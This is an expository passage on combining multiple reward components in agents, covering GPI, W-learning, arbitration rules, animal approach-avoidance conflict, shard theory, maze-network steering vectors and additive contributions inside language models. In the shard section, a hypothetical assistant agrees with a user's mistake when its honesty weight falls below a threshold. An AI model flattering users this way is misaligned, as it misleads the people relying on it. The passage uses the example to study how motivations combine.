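| Reward 1, then reward 2, under policy 1 | 0.9, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Reward 1, then reward 2, under policy 2 | 0, 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Total under either policy | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Either goal beats staying under both policies, so the agent commits to one, whereas adding egocentric values keeps it in place.

GPI can still choose a compromise action, because it assumes the agent will follow one of the known policies only after the current action. If nothing follows the current action, every policy gives it the same value, and GPI ranks the actions as a sum does. It therefore takes the second action in the example with the value of −10.

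A slightly longer task separates GPI from all the other rules. Suppose a robot can sweep, which earns 0.11 on every step, or spend one step picking up a toy, which earns 1 but can happen only once. The discount is 0.9:

| | Pick up the toy | Sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying component | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sweeping component | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| Sum | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| GPI score | 1.99 | 1.90 at most |

Sweeping has both the higher sum and the highest single value. W-learning also chooses sweeping, because the sweeping component would lose 0.11 if ignored and the tidying component only 0.1. The robot faces the same values at the next step, so under all three rules it sweeps forever and earns a total of 1.1. With GPI, it picks up the toy first and earns 1.99. W-learning fails here because it calculates each loss as if the ignored component's preferred action will be taken on the next step, so it counts only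 one step of delay when tidying is delayed forever.

GPI's guarantee is that, from every state, the agent earns at least as much combined reward as it would by following any one of the known policies throughout. Hunt and colleagues proved an entropy-regularized version, in which the agent chooses at random with probabilities

$$\pi(a|s)\ \propto\ \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)\right)$$

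where the Q-functions are now soft values for the combined reward. The agent's reward plus entropy bonuses is then at least as high as under any of the original policies.

Hunt and colleagues call GPI pessimistic, in contrast to averaging soft values, because its score for an action never exceeds the action's true value under the best possible policy. This guarantee may be of little use if none of the known policies does well on the combined reward. GPI also gives full credit for the first step of a detour only if one of the known policies would complete it.

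### Comparing addition, GPI and divergence correction

Hunt and colleagues compared GPI with averaged soft values and with their divergence correction, which subtracts the overestimate from the average. They began with an 8 × 8 grid in which the agent moves diagonally. They trained a policy for each task, then combined pairs of tasks with equal weights, without training on the combined task.

| Tasks | Averaging | GPI | Divergence correction |
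|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | Fails to commit to a side | Good | Good |
| Left and up | Good | Often fails to serve both goals | Good |
| "Tricky" | Poor | Poor | Good |

When the tasks are to go left and to go right, the best plan is to pick one side, as each known policy already does. A compromise works better if the tasks are to go left and to go up, because moving diagonally serves both. Averaging favors this diagonal move even in the far corner of the grid. GPI gives it a lower value because it scores each move as if the agent will then pursue only one of the goals. For the policy that goes left, for example, moving up or down along the way makes little difference, so GPI gives little credit for an early step upward.

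The "tricky" pair is laid out like the researchers' moving-point test, with separate rewards of 1 in the bottom-left corner and shared rewards of 0.75 in the top right. Averaging again favors the separate rewards, and GPI has no policy that would take the agent to the shared ones.

The researchers also compared the methods on tricky tasks for four simulated bodies, one of which was that point. They added a fourth method, a network trained directly on every possible weighting of the two rewards.

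| Body | Averaging | GPI | Divergence correction | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point | Poor | Worse than the correction | Reaches the shared target | Reaches the shared target |
| Arm with five joints | Mostly reaches for a separate target | Mostly reaches for a separate target | Best | Reaches for the shared target |
| Jumping ball | Poor | Largely succeeds | Largely succeeds | Largely succeeds |
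| Four-legged "ant" | Poor | Almost always reaches the shared target | Almost always reaches the shared target | Poor |

GPI's success with the ball and the ant may be related to the discount factor. The shared target is worth 0.75 per step to each component. Ignoring the entropy bonuses, a component's own policy will go there only if it is at least 3 steps closer than the separate target at the ball's discount of 0.9, at least 6 steps closer at the ant's 0.95, and at least 29 steps closer at the 0.99 used for the point and the arm. GPI was therefore more likely to have a policy that would go all the way to the shared target in the ball and ant tasks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the discount factor, because the temperature also varied between tasks, and Hunt and colleagues report that it noticeably affected GPI.

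When the ant had only two separate targets, averaging often left it between them. On that task, GPI did as well as the correction, and direct training did slightly worse. Averaging was not the best method for any of these bodies, but the researchers deliberately chose tasks in which the components conflict. They expected averaging to do well when the components are compatible, as it does in the grid when the goals are left and up.

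GPI can also make an approximate correction safer. The shortcut that learns the correction only for equal weights worked well even for the moving point once the agent scored each action by the higher of the shortcut's value and GPI's score. GPI's score is a lower bound on the action's true value, so taking the higher of the two raises only estimates that are too low.

The practical difficulty with GPI is that the agent has to observe every reward while it learns each policy. The agent can then combine any number of policies under any weights.

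### Eight methods in the house robot

Humphrys compared methods for choosing between components in the simulated house robot that vacuums, watches strangers and puts out fires. Six of the eight methods have scores, along with a hand-written program:

| Method | How the robot chooses | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single learner | Learns the whole task at once | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program | Follows a strict order of priorities | 8.6 |
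| W-learning, partial state | Obeys the component with the largest learned loss | 13.4 |
| Learned switch | Learns which component to obey in each state | 13.6 |
| W-learning, full state | Obeys the component with the largest learned loss | 14.9 |
| Highest value | Obeys the component with the highest value | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | Calculates the losses on the spot | 18.2 |
| Largest sum | Takes the action with the highest total value | Not tested |
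| Smallest total loss | Obeys the component that costs the others least | Not tested |

The experiment did not test the two methods that consider all the components together, so it cannot show whether following one component is better than adding them all. Humphrys predicted that both untested methods would sometimes dither, switching between goals without completing any.

The learned losses were less accurate when each component received only part of the state. The fire component received the direction of the smoke but not the location of the dirt, so it learned one loss for each smoke direction, averaged over situations where the dirt component would have gone the same way and situations where it would not. Negotiated W-learning avoids this by comparing the components' values for the actions at hand. Each decision took 2.3 rounds on average and at most five.

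The highest-value rule did better than its flaw would suggest. Humphrys explains that, in the house, a detour rarely helps one component a lot while setting another back only a little. Most components move the robot toward something. If two directions are almost equally good for the leading component, they are usually about equally good for the other component too.

For the highest-value rule and the three versions of W-learning, Humphrys used a genetic algorithm to tune the size of each component's rewards. The table gives the best score the search found, so differences of a point or two may reflect how well the search went. Humphrys did not run this kind of search for the single learner or the learned switch, so the gap between them and negotiated W-learning is hard to attribute to the selection rule alone.

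### Components with incomparable units

The search over reward sizes was necessary because these rules depend on units, just as sums do. In a companion paper, Humphrys considers a robot whose wall-following component has a reward of 1 while every other component has a reward of 0.001. Under W-learning, the wall-following component would win almost every decision, and the robot would spend its time standing next to a wall.

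Rescaling by hand is manageable when one designer writes all the components. It is harder when different people write them, each with their own idea of what a reward of 1 means. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that no rule fully solves this problem. As Simpkins and Isbell summarize the result, a good rule should meet five conditions:

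- It works for any set of components.
- If every component prefers the same action, the agent takes that action.
- The choice between two actions does not depend on what other actions are available.
- Multiplying one component's values by a positive number does not change the choice.
- No single component always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no rule meets all five conditions. The proof uses economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, treating components as voters and actions as candidates.

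Each obvious rule breaks a different condition. Adding the values breaks the fourth, because the chosen action depends on their units. Always obeying the same component breaks the fifth. Multiplying the components' values would meet the other four conditions, but it works only if all the values are positive. If one action has a value of −1 under both components and another has a value of −2 under both, their products are 1 and 4, so the rule chooses the worse action.

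Rescaling each component's values to run from 0 to 1, as Tajmajer does for the vacuum cleaner, breaks the third condition. Suppose actions A and B have values 1 and 0 for component 1, and 0 and 1 for component 2. If component 1 has a weight of 1.1 and component 2 a weight of 1, A wins by 1.1 to 1. If we add an action C with value −9 for component 1 and 0 for component 2, component 1's rescaled values for A, B and C become 1, 0.9 and 0. B's total rises to 0.99 + 1 = 1.99, while A's stays at 1.1. Adding C changes the choice from A to B, even though C is no better than A for either component.

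The fourth condition is desirable only when nobody has decided how the components' rewards compare. If a designer has chosen the weights deliberately, the agent's choice should depend on them.

### Learned arbitration

Bhat and colleagues suggested giving up the fifth condition by adding a special component, a kind of benevolent dictator, that settles conflicts. Simpkins and Isbell turned this into an algorithm called Arbi-Q, in which an *arbitrator* learns by trial and error which component to obey in each state, using a separate reward for the agent's overall performance. In the world with a rabbit, food and a wolf, this reward was the same score they used to judge the rabbit's performance.

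Arbi-Q's arbitrator uses only the components' first choices, not their values, so multiplying the wolf component's rewards by ten no longer harmed the rabbit's performance. Arbi-Q also learned equally well with egocentric components and with components trained by Sarsa.

Someone still has to write the overall reward, and it is easy to get wrong. Humphrys's first scoring rule for the house robot gave 1 point for each arrival at the charging plug. The genetic algorithm found a robot that jumped in and out of the plug nonstop and scored 29.6 points per 100 steps, more than any of the sensible robots. Humphrys then cut the arrival reward to 0.1 points.

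Arbi-Q can also lose much of the benefit of splitting the task. The rabbit's components need only 625 states each, but an arbitrator that considers the positions of the rabbit, food and wolf needs 15,625. It chooses between two components, so it has to learn 31,250 values. A single learner with four actions would need 62,500, only twice as many.

Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Arbi-Q learned far more slowly than the summing agent in Simpkins and Isbell's own graphs. They also explain that obeying one component at a time works poorly in this kind of world because the predator follows the rabbit almost all the time. The rabbit ignores the predator when the food component is in control, and ignores the food when the predator component is. The best move is usually the safe move that leads toward food.

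Their own arbitrator, GRACIAS, also adds the components' values, but it uses the overall reward to learn a weight w_i(s) between 0 and 1 for each component in each state. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum. Unlike Tajmajer's weights, which depend on how much reward is at stake for each component, these weights can adapt to any consequence that affects the overall reward.

Suitable weights can compensate even for egocentric values. In the stay-put example, if one component has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of w, staying has a total value of 0.9(1 + w) and the first component's goal has a total value of 1. The agent chooses that goal if w is below 1/9. The arbitrator therefore has to learn very unequal weights in that state, which is close to following a single component.

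Gupta and colleagues tested GRACIAS on a racetrack, the video game Qbert and a version of the rabbit world. When they gave the components mismatched reward scales, the plain sum and Arbi-Q both ended up with poor policies, and Arbi-Q also learned slowly. GRACIAS learned good policies on all three tasks. A single deep learner eventually reached similar scores, but took longer.

With well-matched scales, the plain sum did as well as GRACIAS in the rabbit world and on the racetrack, and learned slightly faster at first because it had no weights to learn. But in Qbert it never learned a good policy, even after the researchers searched for suitable reward scales. They suspect that the importance of each component in Qbert changes too much from state to state for any fixed scaling to work. A fixed scaling is enough in the rabbit world because the predator component gives every safe move the same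 value, so the food component only has to determine which of them is chosen.

### Confidence and close contests

Some agents choose between components based on each one's confidence. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) tested this on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that must swing its free end up to a certain height. An attempt that does not reach that height within 500 steps scores −500.

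Liu trained eight networks on the task and summarized each as a list of rules of the form "in this kind of situation, take this action". A rule's confidence is how often the network took that action in that situation. At each step, the combined agent looked up the rules that matched its situation and followed the most confident one. It scored −443 on average, while an agent that followed a matching rule at random scored −187.

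The result reversed when Liu changed how the rules were recorded:

| Actions used to build the rules | Most confident rule | Random matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws made during training | −443 | −187 |
| Each network's most likely action | −142 | −234 |

During training, the networks sampled their actions from a probability distribution, but in the tests they always took their most likely action. Liu concludes that this mismatch caused the first result, so the experiment is not evidence that choosing by confidence is generally worse than choosing at random. It does show that performance can depend heavily on what the confidence measures. The matching rules disagreed at nearly 90% of steps in both versions, so the agent's performance depended almost entirely on how it chose between them. Liu's confidence measures how consistently a network acted, not how much reward the action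 brought, so it differs from a Q-value.

Liu's study also includes two tasks on which GPI failed. GPI's guarantee assumes accurate values, but the networks that estimated each policy's values had learned almost the same value for every state and action. On Acrobot, the GPI agent took the same action on all 50,000 test steps and scored −499.6. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, it scored 9.3. Averaging the original networks' action scores instead earned the maximum of 500 on CartPole but −500 on Acrobot.

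Rules that always pick a winner have another drawback, which does not depend on how the agent learned its values. Drousiotis, Spirakis and Nikoletseas (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations of Competition for Conscious Access*, study a model in which mental representations compete for a single place in consciousness. They prove that a selection rule cannot both always give the place to the highest scorer and respond only slightly to small changes in the scores. If one competitor scores 0 and the other scores x, the second competitor's probability of winning must be 0 when x is just below 0 and 1 when x is just above it, so the probability jumps at the tie.

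The jump does little harm if the scores measure the combined reward, because two actions with nearly equal scores are then nearly equally good. With the highest-value rule, it can do a lot of harm. In the example where component 1 assigns the two actions values of 1 and 0.95, and component 2 assigns the first a value of −10, the outcome depends on component 2's value for the second action. If that value is 0.99, the rule follows component 1 and the agent receives −9. If it is 1.01, the rule follows component 2 and the agent receives 1.96, so a change of 0.02 in one value changes the combined reward by almost 11.

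Choosing at random with Boltzmann probabilities removes the jump but not the loss. Near the tie, the agent follows each component about half the time and earns about −3.5 on average. W-learning handles this example much better, because component 2's loss is about 11 and component 1's is only 0.05, so a small change in either value does not change the choice.

Sharper competition can also favor the less valuable competitor. In the model of Drousiotis and colleagues, competitors can raise their scores through effort. Suppose one is worth 1 and another is worth 0.9 but needs half as much effort to raise its score by the same amount. At high temperatures, the more valuable one wins more than half the time. When the temperature drops slightly below 1, the less valuable one does, because a small lead in score now matters enough to justify the extra effort.

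## What this implies for agents with conflicting motivations

A designer can choose how a robot combines its value functions, but researchers have to use behavior or internal measurements to infer how an animal or a trained network does so.

### Approach and avoidance

The psychologist Neal Miller trained hungry rats to go down a short alley for food, then gave them an electric shock when they reached it. On later runs the rats tended to go partway and stop. The biographical entry *Miller, Neal Elgar* reports that they stopped farther away after stronger shocks, and that Miller published a theory of such conflicts in 1944. As Miller later set it out in *Comments on Theoretical Models*, the theory has five assumptions:

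1. The tendency to approach a goal is stronger the closer the animal is to it.
2. The tendency to avoid a feared place is also stronger the closer the animal is to it.
3. Avoidance increases more steeply than approach as the animal gets closer.
4. A stronger drive, such as greater hunger or fear, raises the tendency at every distance.
5. When two incompatible responses conflict, the animal makes the stronger one.

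Suppose a rat that is x meters from the food has an approach tendency of 6 − x and an avoidance tendency of 10 − 5x. It walks toward the food as long as approach is stronger, and stops where the two are equal:

| | Approach | Avoidance | Stopping distance | Strength of both tendencies there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rat | 6 − x | 10 − 5x | 1 m | 5 |
| After a stronger shock | 6 − x | 14 − 5x | 2 m | 4 |
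| When hungrier | 8 − x | 10 − 5x | 0.5 m | 7.5 |

Extra hunger brings the rat closer to the food, but it also makes the conflict more intense, because both tendencies are stronger at the new stopping point.

Judson Brown tested the first four assumptions in 1948. He trained one group of rats to run down an alley to food and another to avoid a place in the same alley where they had been shocked. Each rat wore a harness attached to a recorder, which measured in grams how hard the rat pulled when Brown stopped it at a particular point. Rats stopped near the food pulled harder than those stopped farther away, and Miller reports that the results confirmed the theory's predictions. Because each rat had learned only one of the two tendencies, the experiment did not test the fifth assumption.

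That assumption is a rule for choosing one component at a time, like the highest-value rule. The rat never blends two movements, but it still ends up somewhere neither tendency alone would leave it. Adding would take it to the same place, because if each tendency is the slope of a value function, the summed value peaks where the tendencies are equal. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* describes the classic model this way, as the difference between the two gradients, and notes that the animal may move back and forth around the crossing point. We therefore can't tell from the stopping point alone whether a brain adds its motivations or follows the stronger one.

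The rat gets stuck only because avoidance is steeper. If approach were steeper, a rat slightly closer than the crossing point would run to the food, and one slightly farther away would retreat. For the same reason, the theory predicts that an animal midway between two attractive places will soon go to one of them, since a small step toward either makes that place's pull stronger than the other's. Between two feared places, a step toward either strengthens the push back to the middle. The introductory psychology text *Motivational conflicts* gives the example that animals caught between a fire and a river are likely to jump around, paw the ground or call out before they finally plunge into the water.

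Stopping partway can be a good compromise or a bad one. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* gives the example of a campfire, which can warm a person who stays far enough away to avoid a burn. But if a rat stops a meter short of the end of an alley, where there is both food and a shock, it gets neither. The result is the same as if it had never set out, except that it has used energy. If the food is worth the shock, the rat should keep going, and if not, it should stay where it started. Stopping partway makes sense only if the rat learns something there, such as whether the shock is still on.

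How much an animal eats may reveal little about the conflict. *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* describes hungry mice in a chamber with liquid food on a metal grid that could be electrified and a safe area next to it. With the current off, the mice quickly went to the food. At 0.12 milliamps they left most of it, and at 0.7 milliamps they ate about as little. But maps of their positions showed that they moved around the chamber very differently at the two currents.

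### Displacement activity

An animal with two conflicting drives sometimes does something that serves neither, which is called *displacement activity*. *Motivational conflicts* gives the example of a shopper who scratches their head when they can afford only one of several items. The usual explanation is that the two strong drives block each other, so a weaker third behavior occurs instead.

Adding values can produce the same effect:

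| | Feed | Flee | Groom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Fear | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Need to groom | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The animal grooms, although its need to groom is only a tenth as strong as its hunger or fear. Grooming is not a compromise action, because it has the highest value under one of the components. It is also chosen for a different reason than driving straight ahead is for the vacuum cleaner. Both of the vacuum cleaner's conflicting components give driving straight ahead a fairly high value, whereas hunger and fear neither raise nor lower the value of grooming.

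In this model, displacement activity occurs only when the two drives are nearly equal. If hunger's values grew to 1.2 for feeding and −1.2 for fleeing, feeding would total 0.2 and the animal would eat. An animal that always followed its strongest drive would feed or flee and never groom, so displacement activity suggests that the drives weaken each other's influence.

### A separate learner for each bodily need

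*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares an agent that adds up separate values for its needs with an agent that has a single learner. Both lived in a small grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. Each agent had four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, which fell slowly unless it visited the right resource. The levels started at 0.5, and the aim was to keep all four at 5. The agents saw only the squares around them and had to learn during a single life of 30,000 steps.

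The divided agent had four networks, each rewarded for improving one level, and took the action with the highest total Q-value. The single learner was rewarded for improving all four levels together. Both agents had about 1.09 million trainable parameters and received the same information.

The researchers varied how long the agents took many random actions at the start. The single learner needed a long period of random exploration to do well. The divided agent did at least as well as the best single learners, even when only 1% of its actions were random from the start.

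Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the components makes the agent explore. When the food component has the most influence, it takes the agent to places the water component would not have chosen, and the water component can learn from the visit. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how often the components disagreed or whether disagreement led to new places. Other features of the setup probably helped the sum work well, such as the discount factor of only 0.5, which makes attractors less likely.

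The two agents also had different rewards. Let d_i be the distance of level i from its target. The rewards were the reductions in these quantities:

$$\text{single learner: } \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} d_i^4}, \qquad \text{each component: } d_i^2$$

The components' rewards add up to the reduction in the sum of the squares, which is not the single learner's reward. If all four levels are 4 below target, the single learner's quantity is 32 and the components' add up to 64.

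This difference matters most in the second experiment. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far above its target, and measured how well the agents maintained the other three. The divided agent continued almost as before, while the single learner did much worse and did not clearly recover. Before the change, correcting a shortfall of 1 in one level, with the others on target, earned the single learner a reward of 1. Afterward it earned only

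$$\sqrt{15^4+1}-\sqrt{15^4}\approx 0.002$$

The component for that level still earned 1. Much of the divided agent's advantage in this test may therefore come from the reward formula. A single learner rewarded for reducing the sum of the squares would be a fairer comparison.

### How shards might bid

A trained network may develop several motivations even if its designers gave it one reward. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory partly to explain how this happens in people. In an example from CHAI's summary, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. Similar situations later activate those thoughts again.

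In a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, LawrenceC explains that shards bid for plans rather than voting directly on actions. If remembering the taste of juice has often led a baby to choose plans that involve drinking juice, reinforcement strengthens the tendency to recall that taste at useful moments. The juice shard only has to influence the part of the mind that makes plans, in a way that has worked before, and does not have to work out a plan itself.

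If shards bid on whole plans, they could avoid the overestimate that comes from adding egocentric values. In the stay-put example, the plans would be to take goal 1, take goal 2 or stay forever. Each shard would assign 1 to taking its own goal and 0 to the other two plans. Staying forever would total 0, because both shards would be evaluating the same future. The shards could still compromise between whole plans.

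Proponents describe the final choice in different ways. *Broad picture of human values* compares choosing a career to a popularity contest among shards over different pictures of the future, which sounds like adding votes. In a reply to LawrenceC, someone who wrote an earlier theory of subagents describes a mechanism that selects one winning bid, partly based on which subagents made successful predictions in the past. Under that rule, a plan that every subagent ranked second would never win.

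*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* tries to put numbers on bids. It imagines one shard that favors eating doughnuts and another that favors being thin, and gives each a number of bids in each context:

| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

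The framework leaves open whether a shard's bids from different contexts add or multiply, and the answer can change which shard is stronger. Suppose there is a mirror in the room and a doughnut in each of two neighboring rooms. If bids add, the thinness shard is stronger, with 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 against the doughnut shard's 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. If they multiply, the doughnut shard is stronger, with 25 against 10. Researchers could test for such reversals, though the second doughnut might count for less than the first, which would change the numbers.

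These are sums over the contexts that activate one shard. They set how much influence each shard has, much like state-dependent weights, but they don't determine how the agent combines different shards' preferences. The framework would fail for an agent if no consistent set of bids predicted its behavior, or if the list of bids had to be as long as a list of everything the agent does.

It is also unclear whether shards have value functions to combine. When a commenter on *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* asked what stops people from explaining any behavior by saying a shard bid for it, the answer was basically that shards are fairly farsighted maximizers of expected utility. Such shards would have something like Q-functions. But LawrenceC says shards do not plan by default and only carry out strategies that reinforcement has taught them. A learned habit may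 make an action more likely without containing an estimate of the action's value.

Training could build one tightly connected circuit instead of separate shards, with every reward slightly changing the response to every situation. The network could also settle a conflict early, while interpreting its input, and then produce a single recommendation. In both cases, a sum of bids might describe the behavior well even though the network computes no such sum.

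### What follows if bids add

If each shard is active only in some contexts, conflicting shards can interfere with each other only in situations that activate both. Even when the agent always follows the stronger shard, changes of context can keep it from finishing anything. Suppose the agent is outside a room with a doughnut and two mirrors. The doughnut shard leads by 5 bids to 1, so the agent goes in. Inside, the bids add up to 21 for the thinness shard and 12 for the doughnut shard, so the agent leaves. It can keep going in and out indefinitely, like a rat moving back and forth around its stopping point.

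Training can correct a bad sum if the agent encounters the situation often enough. Suppose the shards contribute scores z_i(a) that add up to a total for each action, and the network turns the totals into probabilities π with the Boltzmann rule at a temperature of 1. Policy-gradient methods, a common way of training such networks, make an action more likely when it leads to more reward than usual and less likely when it leads to less. They do this by following the slope

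$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial z_i(b)} = \mathbf{1}[a=b]-\pi(b)$$

where the first term on the right is 1 if a and b are the same action and 0 otherwise. The right side does not depend on i, so the pressure on the scores is the same for every shard. Training improves the total without requiring any single shard's scores to make sense by themselves.

As a result, the correction may not carry over to new situations. Suppose that in front of a red barrier, two shards' values add up to 1 for going left, 1.2 for going straight and 1 for going right. After some crashes, the network might learn to avoid red barriers by recognizing them and subtracting 1 from the total for going straight. But if the recognizer did not respond to a blue barrier, that total would still be 1.2, and the network would crash. Mitra and colleagues' racing drone had a related problem when it encountered new combinations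 of track and gate size.

Adding value functions can also mislead someone who tries to infer the agent's goals from its behavior. The two steering components −(a + 1)² and −(a − 1)² add up to −2a² − 2, which gives the same choices as a single component, −2a², that is highest when the agent goes straight. An observer could easily conclude that the agent wants to go straight, although neither component is highest there. That conclusion would predict the agent's behavior well until one component became inactive, and the agent would then steer to −1 or 1.

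An observer could make the same mistake about a rat that stops a meter from the food, by concluding that it likes that spot. Changing one motivation at a time can help test this. If the rat stops closer to the food when it is hungrier and farther away after a stronger shock, a fixed preference for the spot is a poor explanation.

People who train AI systems might hope that a system with mostly good motivations will behave mostly well. If the motivations add, its behavior may not change in proportion to their strength. Suppose an assistant can correct a user's mistake, give a vague answer or agree with the user. Honesty values these at 1, 0.6 and 0, and a tendency to flatter values them at 0, 0.6 and 1. If honesty has a share w of the total weight, the three actions score w, 0.6 and 1 − w. The assistant's choice depends on w as follows:

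| Honesty's share of the weight | Action with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | Agree |
| 40–60% | Give a vague answer |
| Above 60% | Correct the mistake |

Raising honesty's share from 5% to 35% would not change this decision. A test of the assistant's behavior might therefore miss a large change in its motivations, or detect a tiny one that crossed a threshold. If the assistant instead chose at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, its behavior would change more gradually.

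### The maze-solving network

The discussion of *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* proposes testing the idea on a network that looks for cheese in a maze, with one shard for going to the cheese and another for going to the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied such a network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project led by Turner, who helped develop shard theory.

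During the network's training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right of the maze, so going to the cheese and going to that area earned the same reward and never conflicted. The researchers then put the cheese in other places. In about 5,200 mazes where the path to the cheese separated from the path to the corner, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. In many of the others, it headed for the corner instead.

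The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner, when it was only a few steps from the square where the paths separated, and when its straight-line distance to that square was short. Straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that plans well, because the agent can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, which fits shard theory's view that goals depend on context.

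A statistical model using these distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the network would reach the cheese. The model eliminated a little over a third of the wrong guesses, so context explains some of the network's choices but leaves many unexplained. The model adds the effects of the three distances by design, so its success isn't evidence that the network adds bids.

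The mazes are a poor place to look for compromise actions. They have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. Where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate, each move leads to one or the other, with no passage between them. In some mazes the network reached neither, but this could have several causes. For instance, it sometimes stopped short of the corner even when heading there.

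The researchers also found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer of the network, that tracked the location of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network toward the matching part of the maze.

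This is good evidence that the network has a partly separate mechanism for pursuing cheese. But the channels seem to represent where the cheese is rather than a value for each action. They are also only part of the mechanism, because moving the cheese itself redirected the network more reliably than changing all 11 channels did.

Mini and colleagues then changed the network's behavior with *steering vectors*, patterns of activity that researchers add to or subtract from a network's own. To make the cheese vector, they recorded the network's activity with cheese in the maze and subtracted its activity without cheese. They made the top-right vector similarly, by comparing a maze that had an open path to the extreme top-right square with the original maze.

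| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No change in cheese-seeking | Much less cheese-seeking |
| Top-right | More movement toward the corner | No less movement toward the corner |

If each vector simply raised or lowered a shard's contribution to a sum, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects on the network's preferences. The effects were lopsided, which suggests that the later layers do something more complicated than adding. A ceiling effect might explain part of the asymmetry, since a network that is already very likely to pursue the cheese can't become much more likely to do so. But subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. So the vector seems mainly to change whether the network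 detects cheese at that location, and may not change how much it values cheese.

When the researchers added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, they got both effects. They were surprised that the vectors did not "destructively interfere", meaning that neither spoiled the other's effect. However, both changes make the corner more attractive relative to the cheese, so this did not test two opposed motivations. Adding both vectors would not be much of a test either, since adding the cheese vector has no effect.

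A better test would use an open space, with the cheese on one side and the corner on the other. The researchers could strengthen the attraction to cheese by raising an activation in one of the cheese channels, strengthen the attraction to the corner with the top-right vector, and see whether the network heads between the two. Heading between them at first could still be sensible if the network had time to turn toward one of them, so blocking the middle would make the test more informative.

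### Sums inside language models

A language model adds up contributions from its attention heads and feedforward layers, then uses the total to compute a score for each possible next token. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of models that have learned conflicting facts, separated the scores into these contributions with an error of no more than 0.0001.

The contributions can oppose each other. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced how a model labels a new item after seeing labeled examples in its prompt. A group of heads in the last six layers contributed most to the answer's score, while the final feedforward layers favored the most frequent label and opposed a change of answer. The heads that wrote the answer copied information that earlier heads had gathered. The part that contributes most to a score may therefore not be where the preference began, which would make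 a shard harder to find from the final sum alone.

Opposing contributions can also make the sum correct. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a small model with two attention heads had to pick the name that appeared once in a sequence over the name that appeared twice. One head raised the scores of both names, and the other mostly lowered the score of the wrong one. Neither head fully solved the task alone, but training had fitted them to each other, so their contributions to the wrong name's score nearly cancelled and the correct name scored higher.

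*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this process as an auction of ideas and gives an invented example with six words. One head adds 1.5 to the score of "fox" and another adds 0.6 to the score of a different word. After the rest of the model has contributed, "fox" has the highest total, 1.305. A third word, which neither head adds to, comes second with 1.13, all of it from other parts of the model. This third word would have won if the first head had added only 1.3 to "fox". Unlike an item in an ordinary auction, which goes to the highest bidder, a word can win through small contributions from many parts.

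Such wins may be common. In *What a Transformer Retrieves and What It Computes*, a draft from June 2026, Scott examined two small versions of the language model Qwen. For each token a model predicted, Scott took the 12 parts of the model that contributed most to the token's score and checked whether any of them alone would have ranked that token first. Scott also compared the predictions with suggestions from a lookup store built from common word sequences, copying rules and simple grammar.

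About 15% of the predicted tokens were not among the store's suggestions. For 84% of these tokens in one model and 76% in the other, none of the top 12 parts would have picked the token on its own. The true shares could be lower, since parts outside the top 12 might have picked some of these tokens. The samples were also small, since 15% of the roughly 300 to 500 predictions in each test is about 45 to 75 tokens.

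These tokens match the form of a compromise action. This isn't surprising, because a compromise among more parts needs less support from each, and Scott estimates that the winning score is spread over the equivalent of about 45 equal parts. But the parts are not value functions, and training has adjusted them to work together, so such a token does not imply that the model had conflicting goals or made a bad choice.

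Compromise also doesn't make a prediction especially fragile. When Scott removed the part that contributed most to a token's score, the prediction changed for 54% and 61% of the tokens in the two models that were not in the store's suggestions, compared with 22% and 26% of those that a single lookup rule had predicted. But most of this difference came from how far the predicted token led the runner-up. In one of the models, among tokens that none of the 12 parts would have picked alone, 69% changed when the lead was small and 7% when it was large.
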